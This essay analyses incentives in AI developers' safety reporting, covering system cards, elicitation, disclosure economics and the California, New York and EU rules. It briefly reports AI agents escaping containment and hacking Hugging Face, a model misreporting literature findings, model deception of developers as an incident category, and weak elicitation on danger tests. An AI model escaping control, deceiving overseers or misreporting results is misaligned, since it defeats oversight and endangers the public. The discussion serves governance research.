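# Rewarding verified safety over polished reporting in the oversight of AI developers

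## What AI developers report about safety and who relies on it

Frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the current limit of capability, test each new model before releasing it. Some tests measure skills that customers pay for, such as programming. Others look for skills that could do grave harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The developer publishes a system card with the model, which reports on its tests, risks and safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that limits harm from a capability, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its answers or monitoring its users.

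The developer designs or selects most of the tests, judges the results and writes the report. The people who act on that report include governance bodies, the institutions that set or enforce conditions on AI developers (legislatures, regulators, government testing institutes, public buyers and insurers). A governance body wants claims that are true and well tested, but it may get presentation, which is effort that makes a report look better without making its claims truer or better tested. Whether the developer benefits more from presentation or from true, well-tested claims depends largely on the oversight: who tests, who pays the auditor, who may publish, and what follows from the result.

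Developers also write the standards they report against. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the twelve published by December 2025. All twelve include safeguards for released models. Nine define capability thresholds, the levels at which a capability becomes dangerous enough to require new protections, and nine set conditions for halting a release. Only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities when testing it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these voluntary policies served as a foundation for California's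 SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

### One model from test to publication

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which the company released on September 1, 2026. They are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Vetted individuals and organizations can apply for Mythos, which blocks less.

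Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, defines two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known weapon of catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. Footnotes add that the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs, that there are perhaps hundreds of such specialists, and that the weapon could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. The definition includes no test score, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give much advance detail on which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a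 threshold. The company can also change the thresholds. Its policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated novel-weapons threshold among the recent changes.

The capability evaluations came next. They test what a model can do, including harmful things. Anthropic chose them and ran most of them in-house, but outsiders supplied parts of the biological set. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, helped build the virology tests. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, provided unpublished genetic sequences and graded the model's work on them. Experts from inside and outside Anthropic developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. For much of this work, Anthropic used an earlier snapshot of the model without safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the scores.

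The model scored high on automated tests, but experts were less impressed. On two long virology tasks it scored 0.81 and 0.87, where Anthropic regards anything above 0.80 as notable. On virology questions with images it scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.22. On Dyno's prediction task its average beat the 90th-percentile score among human participants. Biologists gave the model a median rating of 2, meaning that its help saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it level with a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert gave it a 4, the rating for insight comparable to a world-leading expert's.

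Based on these results, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but concluded that it had not reached CB-2. Its reasons came mostly from the human exercises, in which the model rarely had new ideas, went along with weak plans, sometimes misreported findings from the literature and offered guesses as firm figures. The company holds this judgment "with some uncertainty". In June, it had already called the same decision about the previous model, Mythos 5, much less clear than earlier ones, and had judged that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

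Outside reviewers who examined the published evidence agreed with the outcome. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* considered it unlikely that the model crosses CB-2. It also noted that the decision may rest on fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic disclosed no third-party check of the biological findings, although it gave outside testers access for other risks. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reached the same view of the successor model, released in November, and asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Their agreement gives the outcome some support, but it is based on evidence that Anthropic selected.

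OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also makes these decisions itself, and it has not always reached the convenient answer. After a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments of its model Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities under its framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra, states that the model meets that threshold. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* reports that the company activated its stricter biological safeguards for a 2025 product without definitive evidence that the model needed them.

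The developer bases its safeguards on this decision. For CB-1, Anthropic uses classifiers (programs that scan conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones), exemptions for vetted users, bounties for people who find ways around the blocks, and security against theft of the model. It blocked a wider range of biology in Mythos 5 and 5.1 than in weaker models, even though it placed both below CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* cites such borderline decisions as a reason to add warning levels between the thresholds. The developer can also adjust its safeguards after publishing the system card. Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that in August 2026 Anthropic cut biology blocks in Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still blocking work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

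Anthropic also decides what to publish. Its system card is more than 200 pages long and comes out with the model. The company publishes a separate risk report, covering all its models, less often and with redactions. The public version omits, for example, many internal measures of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The company says it aims to have credible outside experts review these risk reports, and SecureBio has reported on a recent one.

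### What checking a claim involves

Suppose a developer states that its model gives no meaningful help with a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses nearly the same sentence as an example of a safety claim. Several terms describe the work of checking such a claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four of them, which the table applies to the weapon claim.

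| Term | Meaning | Applied to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Measuring or analyzing a property of a model, or of the organization that operates it | Biologists plan a scenario with the model and rate how much it helped |
| Verification | Confirming whether a specific claim is true | A second party repeats the test and checks whether the result supports "no meaningful help" |
| Assessment | Any work that involves evaluation, verification or both | A biosecurity group runs tests of its own and reviews the developer's |
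| Audit | A systematic, evidence-based examination of an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, to give others assurance | An outside firm studies the full test logs, interviews the staff who made the threshold decision, inspects the safeguards and reports how far others can rely on the claim |

To verify a developer's claims, a governance body also needs evidence that the developer doesn't control. An outsider who reads only the developer's summary can check whether it is consistent, but not whether it is accurate. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose for frontier developers meet this requirement partly by giving auditors deep access to non-public information.

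"External testing" in a system card can mean several things. In the Forum's scheme, an outside assessor may confirm the developer's work by repeating a test or checking whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to build a weapon or just knowledge of microbiology. An assessor may also test the developer's claim with different methods, including attacks on the safeguards. Or the assessor may contribute expertise and staff to the developer's own testing, which does little to challenge the claim. The firms that built and graded biological tests for Mythos 5.1 mostly did this last kind of work. Their names in the system card are evidence that the tests were competent, but not that anyone verified the CB-2 decision.

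### What the model can do, and whether the developer can manage it

The claim about the biological weapon could be true because the model lacks the ability, or because the developer reliably keeps dangerous users away from a model that has it. The Forum describes the same division in most frameworks, where staff assess capabilities and, if the model crosses a threshold, assess whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. Anthropic's case for Mythos 5.1 uses both arguments. It relies mainly on the model's lack of ability for novel weapons, and on the safeguards for known weapons.

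A governance body has to know whether it is asking what a model can do or whether the developer can manage it, because the two questions need different evidence. To find out what a model can do, a tester needs the version without safeguards, good tools and enough time. A tester who has only the public product may measure the model's refusals instead of its abilities. To find out whether the developer can manage the model, the tester needs the product as customers get it and information that is not in the model: how often attackers get past the filters, who holds exemptions, how well the company guards against theft, and whether managers act on what safety staff tell them. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organization, including its use of models that it never releases.

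Evidence about safeguards also goes out of date sooner than evidence about the trained model. A company can loosen a filter overnight, while the model can stay the same for months, although users keep finding better ways to use it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding that was accurate at first may become misleading within days or weeks.

When a developer concedes that its model is dangerous, assessing the model's capabilities becomes somewhat less urgent. Anthropic writes that it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching protections are in place. This is a reasonable use of staff time, but it means the safety claim depends almost entirely on the protections, so readers should expect more evidence about them.

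### Why a low score can flatter

High scores help developers sell models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the launch page for the November models, advertised that the models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The system card for the 5.1 models has about forty pages on commercial capabilities like these and about sixteen on the biological and chemical evaluations.

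Developers have the opposite incentive on dangerous-capability tests, because a low score keeps the model below the threshold and lets the release go ahead without the delay and expense of further safeguards. The 5.1 card reports that Mythos 5.1 leads on most of Anthropic's life-science benchmarks, including protein design, but its argument that the model does not reach the CB-2 threshold rests on the model's weakness at designing anything new. Both can be true because the tests differ, but the developer has reason to try harder on the benchmarks than on the dangerous-capability tests.

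Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance in a test, through tools, prompts, repeated attempts or extra training. A company that skimps on elicitation in a programming benchmark looks worse than its rivals, but if it skimps in a test of weapons-related capabilities, it gets a reassuring result and saves money. This can happen without any intent to deceive, for example when a team stops early because it has a launch date to meet.

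The outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 decision raised this possibility about Dyno's sequence-design task. Human participants had two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, at a list price of $50. Counting an expert's time at $150 to $250 an hour, the reviewers estimated that the humans had received two to ten times the resources, though they could not be certain that a larger budget would have changed the result. Anthropic's own figures partly support this concern. In a second version of the task, it gave the model 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded attempts by an older model to learn from, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. That comparison does not separate the effect of the bigger budget from the effect of the worked examples.

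Outsiders can also catch an inflated product score more easily than an understated danger score. Any customer can rerun a programming benchmark, but very few people outside the company can test the model without its safeguards unless the developer gives them access, as it does with embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work in its offices).

A high score on safeguard tests makes developers look good, since they want to show that their filters stop nearly every attack. Once a company has conceded that a model is dangerous, as OpenAI did with Astra, it no longer benefits from weak tests of the model's abilities, but it can still benefit from testing its filters against weak attackers.

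### Who relies on the reports

Regulators use developers' safety reports to judge whether a company has followed its framework and the reporting laws that now apply to it, and to decide whether to step in. Companies and public agencies that buy AI use the reports to decide whether to use a model, and for which tasks. Brundage and colleagues point out that many buyers lack the expertise to evaluate a frontier model on their own. Buyers also risk a court later finding their decision negligent, because nobody has yet settled what counts as reasonable care.

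Insurers decide whether to cover a developer, or a business that builds on its model, and at what price. The risks are new, poorly measured and possibly catastrophic, so insurers have little evidence to base these decisions on, and some exclude AI-related harm altogether. Investors decide whether to fund a company whose undisclosed safety problems could lose them money. Members of the public decide whether to use the product and, as voters, whether the rules are strict enough. A model's failure may also harm people who never chose to use it.

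These readers need different things from the same document. An insurer wants to know how likely a loss is, which depends on how well the safeguards work in daily use. A government worried about theft of the model needs to know what the model can do with every safeguard removed. A hospital that wants help with patient records may care more about how often the model gets a dose wrong than about either of these.

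## Why presentation can pay better than verification

None of these readers can watch a developer test its models, so they reward what they can see in its report. A developer with a launch date and a limited number of researchers can put time into verification, by testing harder and letting outsiders check the results, or into presentation. Economists' studies of similar choices by teachers, builders and salesmen help explain why even a company with honest staff may favor presentation.

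### Effort follows the reward

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that the tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina gave test answers to her geography classes to improve her own performance rating.

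In the model, an employer wants a worker with limited time to do several tasks. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus that rises with measured performance, and the worker spends time wherever another hour earns the most. If the employer cannot measure one of the tasks, an hour on it earns no bonus, and any bonus for other tasks draws the worker away from it. The harder a task is to measure, the weaker the bonuses should be for other tasks that compete for the worker's time.

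Suppose a homeowner hires a contractor to remodel a house. The homeowner can easily see whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure the contractor's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in their model then pays a fixed sum, with no bonus for punctuality. Commercial construction contracts often do have clauses on timely completion, which Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute to commercial buyers' ability to specify and monitor quality. An employer can safely offer strong rewards for speed once it can measure care.

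In an illustrative example, a developer has 10 units of effort and puts v of them into verification and p into presentation. Readers notice polish more easily than care, so they reward the developer with v + 2p, in the form of sales, easier approvals and a better reputation. The developer earns 10 if it spends all its effort on verification, 20 if it spends it all on presentation, and something in between for any mixture, so it puts all 10 units into presentation.

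Now let a share w of the reward depend on an audit that pays 3 for each unit of verification and nothing for presentation. The total reward becomes

(1 − w)(v + 2p) + 3wv.

A unit of verification earns (1 − w) + 3w, or 1 + 2w, and a unit of presentation earns 2 − 2w. Verification therefore earns more when w is greater than 1/4.

| Share of reward that depends on the audit (w) | Reward per unit of verification | Reward per unit of presentation | Where the developer puts its 10 units |
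|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Presentation |
| 0.20 | 1.4 | 1.6 | Presentation |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Either |
| 0.30 | 1.6 | 1.4 | Verification |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Verification |

In this example, an audit that carries too little weight doesn't change the developer's behavior. At w = 0.2, the developer earns 16 instead of 20 but still spends everything on presentation, so the money spent on the audit produces no extra verification.

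The governance body can also try to change how much credit readers give presentation. If they give k for each unit of presentation instead of 2, verification earns the developer more once w exceeds (k − 1)/(k + 2). The audit then has to account for more than half the reward when k = 4, but only more than a seventh when k = 1.5. If readers gave presentation less credit than verification, the developer would choose verification without any audit. Holmstrom and Milgrom make the same point about employers, who can encourage a task by rewarding it or by removing the rewards for competing tasks.

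Polished reporting may also impress the auditor, particularly one who hopes for more work from the developer. If the audit's reward is 1 for each unit of presentation and 3 for each unit of verification, w must exceed 1/3 for verification to be rewarded more than presentation overall. If the audit's reward is 3 for both, no value of w is large enough.

### What the example leaves out

The developer in the example switches abruptly from one activity to the other because its tenth unit of effort earns as much as its first. In practice, the last week of polishing a report adds less than the first, so a developer will do some of both, and a modest audit may shift its effort a little.

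Testing and reporting can also help each other. A team that has tested a model thoroughly has more to report, and good records make a test easier to check. The formula that Holmstrom and Milgrom derive for the best bonus allows for this. If the employer can measure task 1 exactly and task 2 not at all, the best bonus on task 1 is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

Here B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more work on each task. C₂₂ is how fast the cost of extra work on task 2 rises as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much that cost rises when the worker does more of task 1. If the tasks compete for time, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller than B₁, but if work on one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger. A governance body therefore has reason to worry about reporting that takes staff away from testing, but no reason to discourage clear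 reports on real tests.

Zero verification is too pessimistic a prediction, because people also do some good work without a bonus. The 1991 model assumes that workers enjoy their jobs up to a point, and many safety researchers presumably want to know what their models can do. However, the example assumes that the auditor measures verification perfectly. A real audit will sometimes fail a careful developer or pass a careless one, and the less accurate the audit is, the weaker the case for tying a large reward to it.

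An audit can recreate the problem it is meant to solve. If auditors check the biological tests but not the protections against theft of the AI model, the developer has a reason to move effort from security to biology, just as the teachers would drop whatever the exam leaves out. A fixed wage, the economic model's solution to bad measurement, is not available either, because a governance body controls only part of what a developer earns. Customers and investors will keep paying for an impressive report whatever the regulator does.

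### When silence counts as bad news

Two papers from 1981 give a reason to expect developers to report everything anyway. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman imagines a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and that the seller has counted them and cannot lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. With no label, they conclude that the box is empty. Any seller with at least one apple therefore does better to state the number.

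Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but may not misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything left out is bad, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

AI companies can be expected to disclose weak safety results voluntarily only if readers can check the claims, know what is missing and assume the worst about any gap. Safety reports fall short on all three conditions. If the conditions were met, a company whose filters stop 99% of attacks would publish the figure. The company at 95% would then publish too, so that readers didn't assume its filters were worse, and so on down to the company with the weakest filters, which readers could identify even if it published nothing. A law against lying would then be enough, and nobody would need to require safety reports.

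Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can check on a scale, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. Nobody can easily check the boast, partly because it does not define "best". A claim that a model gives no meaningful help with a weapon is closer to the doctor's boast, since "meaningful" has no agreed measure and few outsiders can test the claim. A score on a named test looks more like the diamond's weight, but its meaning depends on how the developer ran the test. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely gives the precise test conditions, or enough detail to tell whether a developer softened or withheld bad findings.

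Buyers can treat a seller's silence about the number of apples as bad news if they know that the seller has counted them. Milgrom calls his version of this assumption extreme, because the buyer has to be able to verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know." Outsiders seldom have a full list of the tests that an AI developer ran. Suppose ten developers leave the same test out of their system cards. If readers know that all ten ran it, they can infer ten bad results. But if six never ran it, readers can't tell which four are hiding bad results. A developer that expects a bad result then has a reason not to run the test.

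Long reports make gaps harder to notice. In a variant of the salesman model, the buyer can take in only k facts out of a larger number, and the salesman reports the k most favorable. The buyer correctly assumes that each missing fact is no better than the worst one reported, but still doesn't learn what the missing facts are. Most readers of a long system card are in a similar position, because they can't take in everything and the developer usually chooses what goes into the summary.

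People seem to be too trusting when information is withheld. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a game in which one player held private information and decided whether to show it to another. Players showed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback about what had been withheld. The players who withheld information had, on average, correctly predicted this lack of suspicion. Readers of AI safety reports get little such feedback, because a model's worst failures are rare and an undisclosed test result may never come out.

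Specialists are better at noticing gaps, but even they don't always assume the worst. The outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 decision didn't treat the missing third-party check as proof of a bad result.

Partial disclosure is still useful when the figures are true. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants could hand over decisions, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, to any of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Participants who saw each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, avoided most of the bad ones. This effect was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, though it shrank when bad systems made up most of the pool. But the experimenters supplied the accuracy figures. Erlei and colleagues point out that in a real market, a company can choose which benchmarks to put in its documentation.

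Other industries have had the same trouble. Dranove and Jin's review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010), treats why sellers don't disclose everything voluntarily as one of three main theoretical issues. According to research that Erlei and colleagues survey, makers of healthier foods tended to publish nutrition information voluntarily, while makers of less healthy foods often did not, until mandatory labels made the bad features visible. Prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices. Public report cards on health care changed what providers did, but also led some to select their patients. Most of this evidence comes from products much simpler than an AI model, so it supports mandatory disclosure in general more than any particular rule for developers.

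### Why careful developers can lose out

If buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, all sellers get the same price, and those who spent money on quality do worse than those who didn't. Economists call this adverse selection, or the lemons problem, after George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars. In that analysis, owners of good cars kept them off the market when prices were too low.

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that buyers would pay 100 for a model they knew was safe and 60 for one from a careless developer, and that careful testing and safeguards cost 30. If buyers can tell the two apart, the careful developer keeps 70 and the careless one 60. If they can't, and expect half of all models to be safe, they pay 80 for either, so the careful developer keeps 50 and the careless one 80. Once the careful developer notices this and stops testing, buyers lower their expectations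 and pay 60 for any model. Nobody can then buy a safe model, even though buyers would pay 100 for one.

Because there are so few frontier developers, a careful one is more likely to relax its practices than to leave the market. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives some evidence of this pressure, drawing on work by the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks AI companies' safety policies. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, recalled that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could have forced the company to slow down while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet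 its safety thresholds. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

The same account describes easier ways for companies to claim they have kept a safety promise. xAI had a rule against releasing any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week after publishing the rule, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity but did not apply all the safeguards that critics thought its framework required. It said the wording was ambiguous. Google released a much stronger version of its Deep Think reasoning mode and at first pointed to safety tests of an older model, then said it had also run further tests. All these companies have published a safety framework,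 so a buyer who checks only for that would rate them equally.

Gallagher's cases show developers judging their own compliance when the stricter reading of their promises would have delayed them or reduced their sales. The cases come from a group that looks for broken promises, and they don't show that customers moved to the less careful companies.

Better information would solve only part of this problem. Even a buyer who knew which developer was careful might not pay extra to prevent a biological attack, since most of the victims would be other people. A company that paused would also still lose its lead. Verification lets a governance body tell careful developers from careless ones, but the careful ones benefit only if rewards or penalties follow.

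### When reputation, liability and self-interest are enough

Developers have their own reasons to test properly. Klein and Leffler (1981) note in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that economists have long regarded reputations and brand names as private devices that keep sellers to their promises without an outside enforcer. A company that hopes to sell to the same customers for years can lose more from one exposed failure than it saves by skimping. This works only if customers find out about the failure, trace it to the company, and can take their future business elsewhere.

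Many ordinary failures meet these conditions. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies with a customer chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency loses money or reputation. Each firm's cost per unit of output is a + b/n^β, where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, n is the amount of safety training, and b and β set the size of the accident costs and how quickly training reduces them. The firms therefore have a reason to pay for more training, and competition generally leads them to invest more than would maximize the industry's total profits.

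The provider also gains from a safer model, even if nobody blames it for accidents, because it can charge higher fees. But it has to bargain over those fees with each firm and doesn't capture the full value of its safety work, so it may invest too little in it. Frontier developers are usually the provider. Tsoy limits the analysis to lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks.

Liability can work where buyers cannot judge quality in advance. In Grossman's model of warranties, a buyer who can't inspect a machine can still see whether it breaks down. If the machine is worth $1,000 when it works and $200 when it fails, a warranty that pays $800 for a failure leaves the buyer equally well off either way, so the buyer doesn't need to know the machine's quality. The warranty costs the seller an average of $40 per machine if 5% of them fail and $240 if 30% do, so the seller gains from building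 better machines. Buyers would also distrust any seller who offered less than full cover.

The argument assumes that everyone can see the failure, that the buyer's own conduct does not cause it, and that the seller can pay for the damage. A business customer's losses from faulty software may come close to meeting these conditions. A pandemic started with a model's help does not, because investigators might never establish the model's part in it, a user chose to cause the harm, and the damage could exceed everything the developer owns. A company that would go bankrupt long before paying in full has less reason to prevent damage beyond what it can pay for.

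A developer also needs accurate tests for its own purposes. It uses its models to write code and do research, and it would be among the first harmed if one of them damaged its systems or helped someone steal its secrets. That risk may be the strongest private reason to test for capabilities that customers never see. It may also help explain why companies sometimes reach inconvenient conclusions, as OpenAI did about Astra. But thorough testing protects the developer even if it keeps the results to itself, and it has less reason to look for dangers that would mainly harm other people.

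These private incentives may be enough when errors are frequent, customers notice them quickly, and the company can afford to pay for them, as when a chatbot misquotes refund rules. A governance body can then save its auditors for other work. Help with a novel weapon doesn't meet these conditions, because the first clear evidence of a bad safety report could be the attack itself.

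## Requiring safety claims that can be checked

Where market pressure is too weak, a governance body has to require reports from developers and decide what those reports must contain. California, New York and the European Union have each done this. Their rules are similar, requiring a safety framework, a report on each new model and prompt notice of serious incidents. They differ mainly in how much evidence the developer must provide and who can read it.

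### What the rules require

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, as a stricter version that the governor vetoed.

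Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a developer must publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, safeguards, security and use of outside assessors. By the time it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no minimum for outside evaluation, so a developer can report that it used none.

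SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with their own frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amended act, in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It closely follows the text of California's SB 53, but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents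 and a higher penalty for repeat violations. It also creates a state office, paid for by the developers, that can add reporting requirements, and SB 53 contains no comparable power.

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models began on August 2, 2025, and that the Commission's AI Office could enforce them one year later for new models and two years later for existing ones.

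The safety chapter, which appears in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires far more evidence than the American laws do. The developer must send the AI Office a report on each model with all the test results that matter for understanding its risks, and may redact only what national security law requires. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed or an early search finds nobody qualified. The public may see much less, because the developer must publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

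| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a new model | Public summary by release | Public summary by release | Full report to the AI Office, normally by release |
| Outside evaluators | Disclose how far they took part | Disclose how far they took part | Required, with exceptions |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
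| Maximum penalty for a false statement | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None in the Code itself |

California's incident reporting rule has already failed to cover a serious case. AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law counts an event as a critical safety incident if a stolen or uncontrolled model causes death or injury, if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, or if a catastrophic risk comes to pass. For a catastrophic risk to come to pass, more than 50 people must be killed or seriously hurt, or damage must exceed $1 billion.

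New York's act uses the same definition, so its shorter deadline would not have helped. The EU Code sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, with no minimum number of victims or sum of money.

California does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. On December 7, legislators introduced AB 1, which Mowshowitz (2026) endorsed in *RTFB* as bringing SB 53 closer to what it should have been. Congress could override the state laws. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft federal bill, not yet introduced, that would preempt state rules on AI model development for three years.

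### The case for disclosure without audits

A California State Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach", which its supporters count as an advantage. Disclosure adds little work for frontier developers, because they already write system cards and SB 53 accepts a system card that contains the required information. It is also quick to introduce, because a legislature can require reports without first licensing auditors or hiring inspectors. The legislature also avoids writing technical rules that may be out of date within months. Anthropic revised its safety policy five times in 2026, and legislators could hardly have amended a statute that often. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which covers SB 53 and a similar Illinois law, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes this fast.

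Developers also hold much of the expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench bad rules if they act early but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Reports from developers give policymakers evidence for better rules later. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, has argued that SB 53 is stronger because it doesn't prescribe technical details. Gallagher cites this argument and agrees that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards.

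Disclosure laws also turn companies' safety promises into legal obligations. In California, a company that breaks its own safety framework now risks a penalty, whereas before 2026 it risked little more than criticism.

### What the laws leave to the companies

The same penalty gives developers a reason to promise less. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. According to Gallagher, this document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the company's more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. A company may reasonably want to revise its detailed policy without legal risk each time. But Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with the framework because it is easy to comply with. The laws leave companies to decide the substance of the standards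 and to check whether they are met.

SB 53 gives officials few tools to verify what developers report, although Ziosi presents it as a law that trusts developers and empowers government to verify. California's Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, but the law doesn't give the office a right to test a model or inspect a developer's test records. Ziosi and the co-authors accept that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

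The ban on false statements does little to prevent vague ones. To win a case, the attorney general would have to show that a statement was materially false or misleading, and the developer could answer that it had made the statement in good faith. That defense is hard to overcome if the statement has no agreed meaning. A developer that publishes exact figures therefore takes a larger legal risk than one that publishes vague descriptions, so a law that punishes false statements without requiring precise ones gives developers a reason to be vague.

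Requiring disclosure still makes sense before a system of audits exists, since auditors will need claims to audit. A governance body can improve those claims with little effort by prescribing their form. For example, it can require every safety claim to include a threshold, without setting the threshold itself. New York's new office could probably do this through its rulemaking power, while California might need new legislation.

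### Rewriting a vague claim

Meta wrote of its model Llama 3.1 405B, "We have not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using the model. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, criticize this sentence as vague. The sentence would be true whether Meta had found nothing in an excellent study or in a poor one.

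A checkable version might read: "With its refusals removed, Llama 3.1 405B raises the share of science graduates who can write a workable plan for a known chemical weapon by less than 15 percentage points, compared with web search alone." The table gives the remaining details. The figures are invented.

| Part of the claim | Original sentence | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "Meaningful" | A rise of 15 percentage points in the success rate |
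| Test | Not stated | 200 graduates write plans, half with the model and web search, half with web search alone. Experts grade the plans without knowing who had the model |
| Model version | Llama 3.1 405B | The exact files released, identified by a digital fingerprint |
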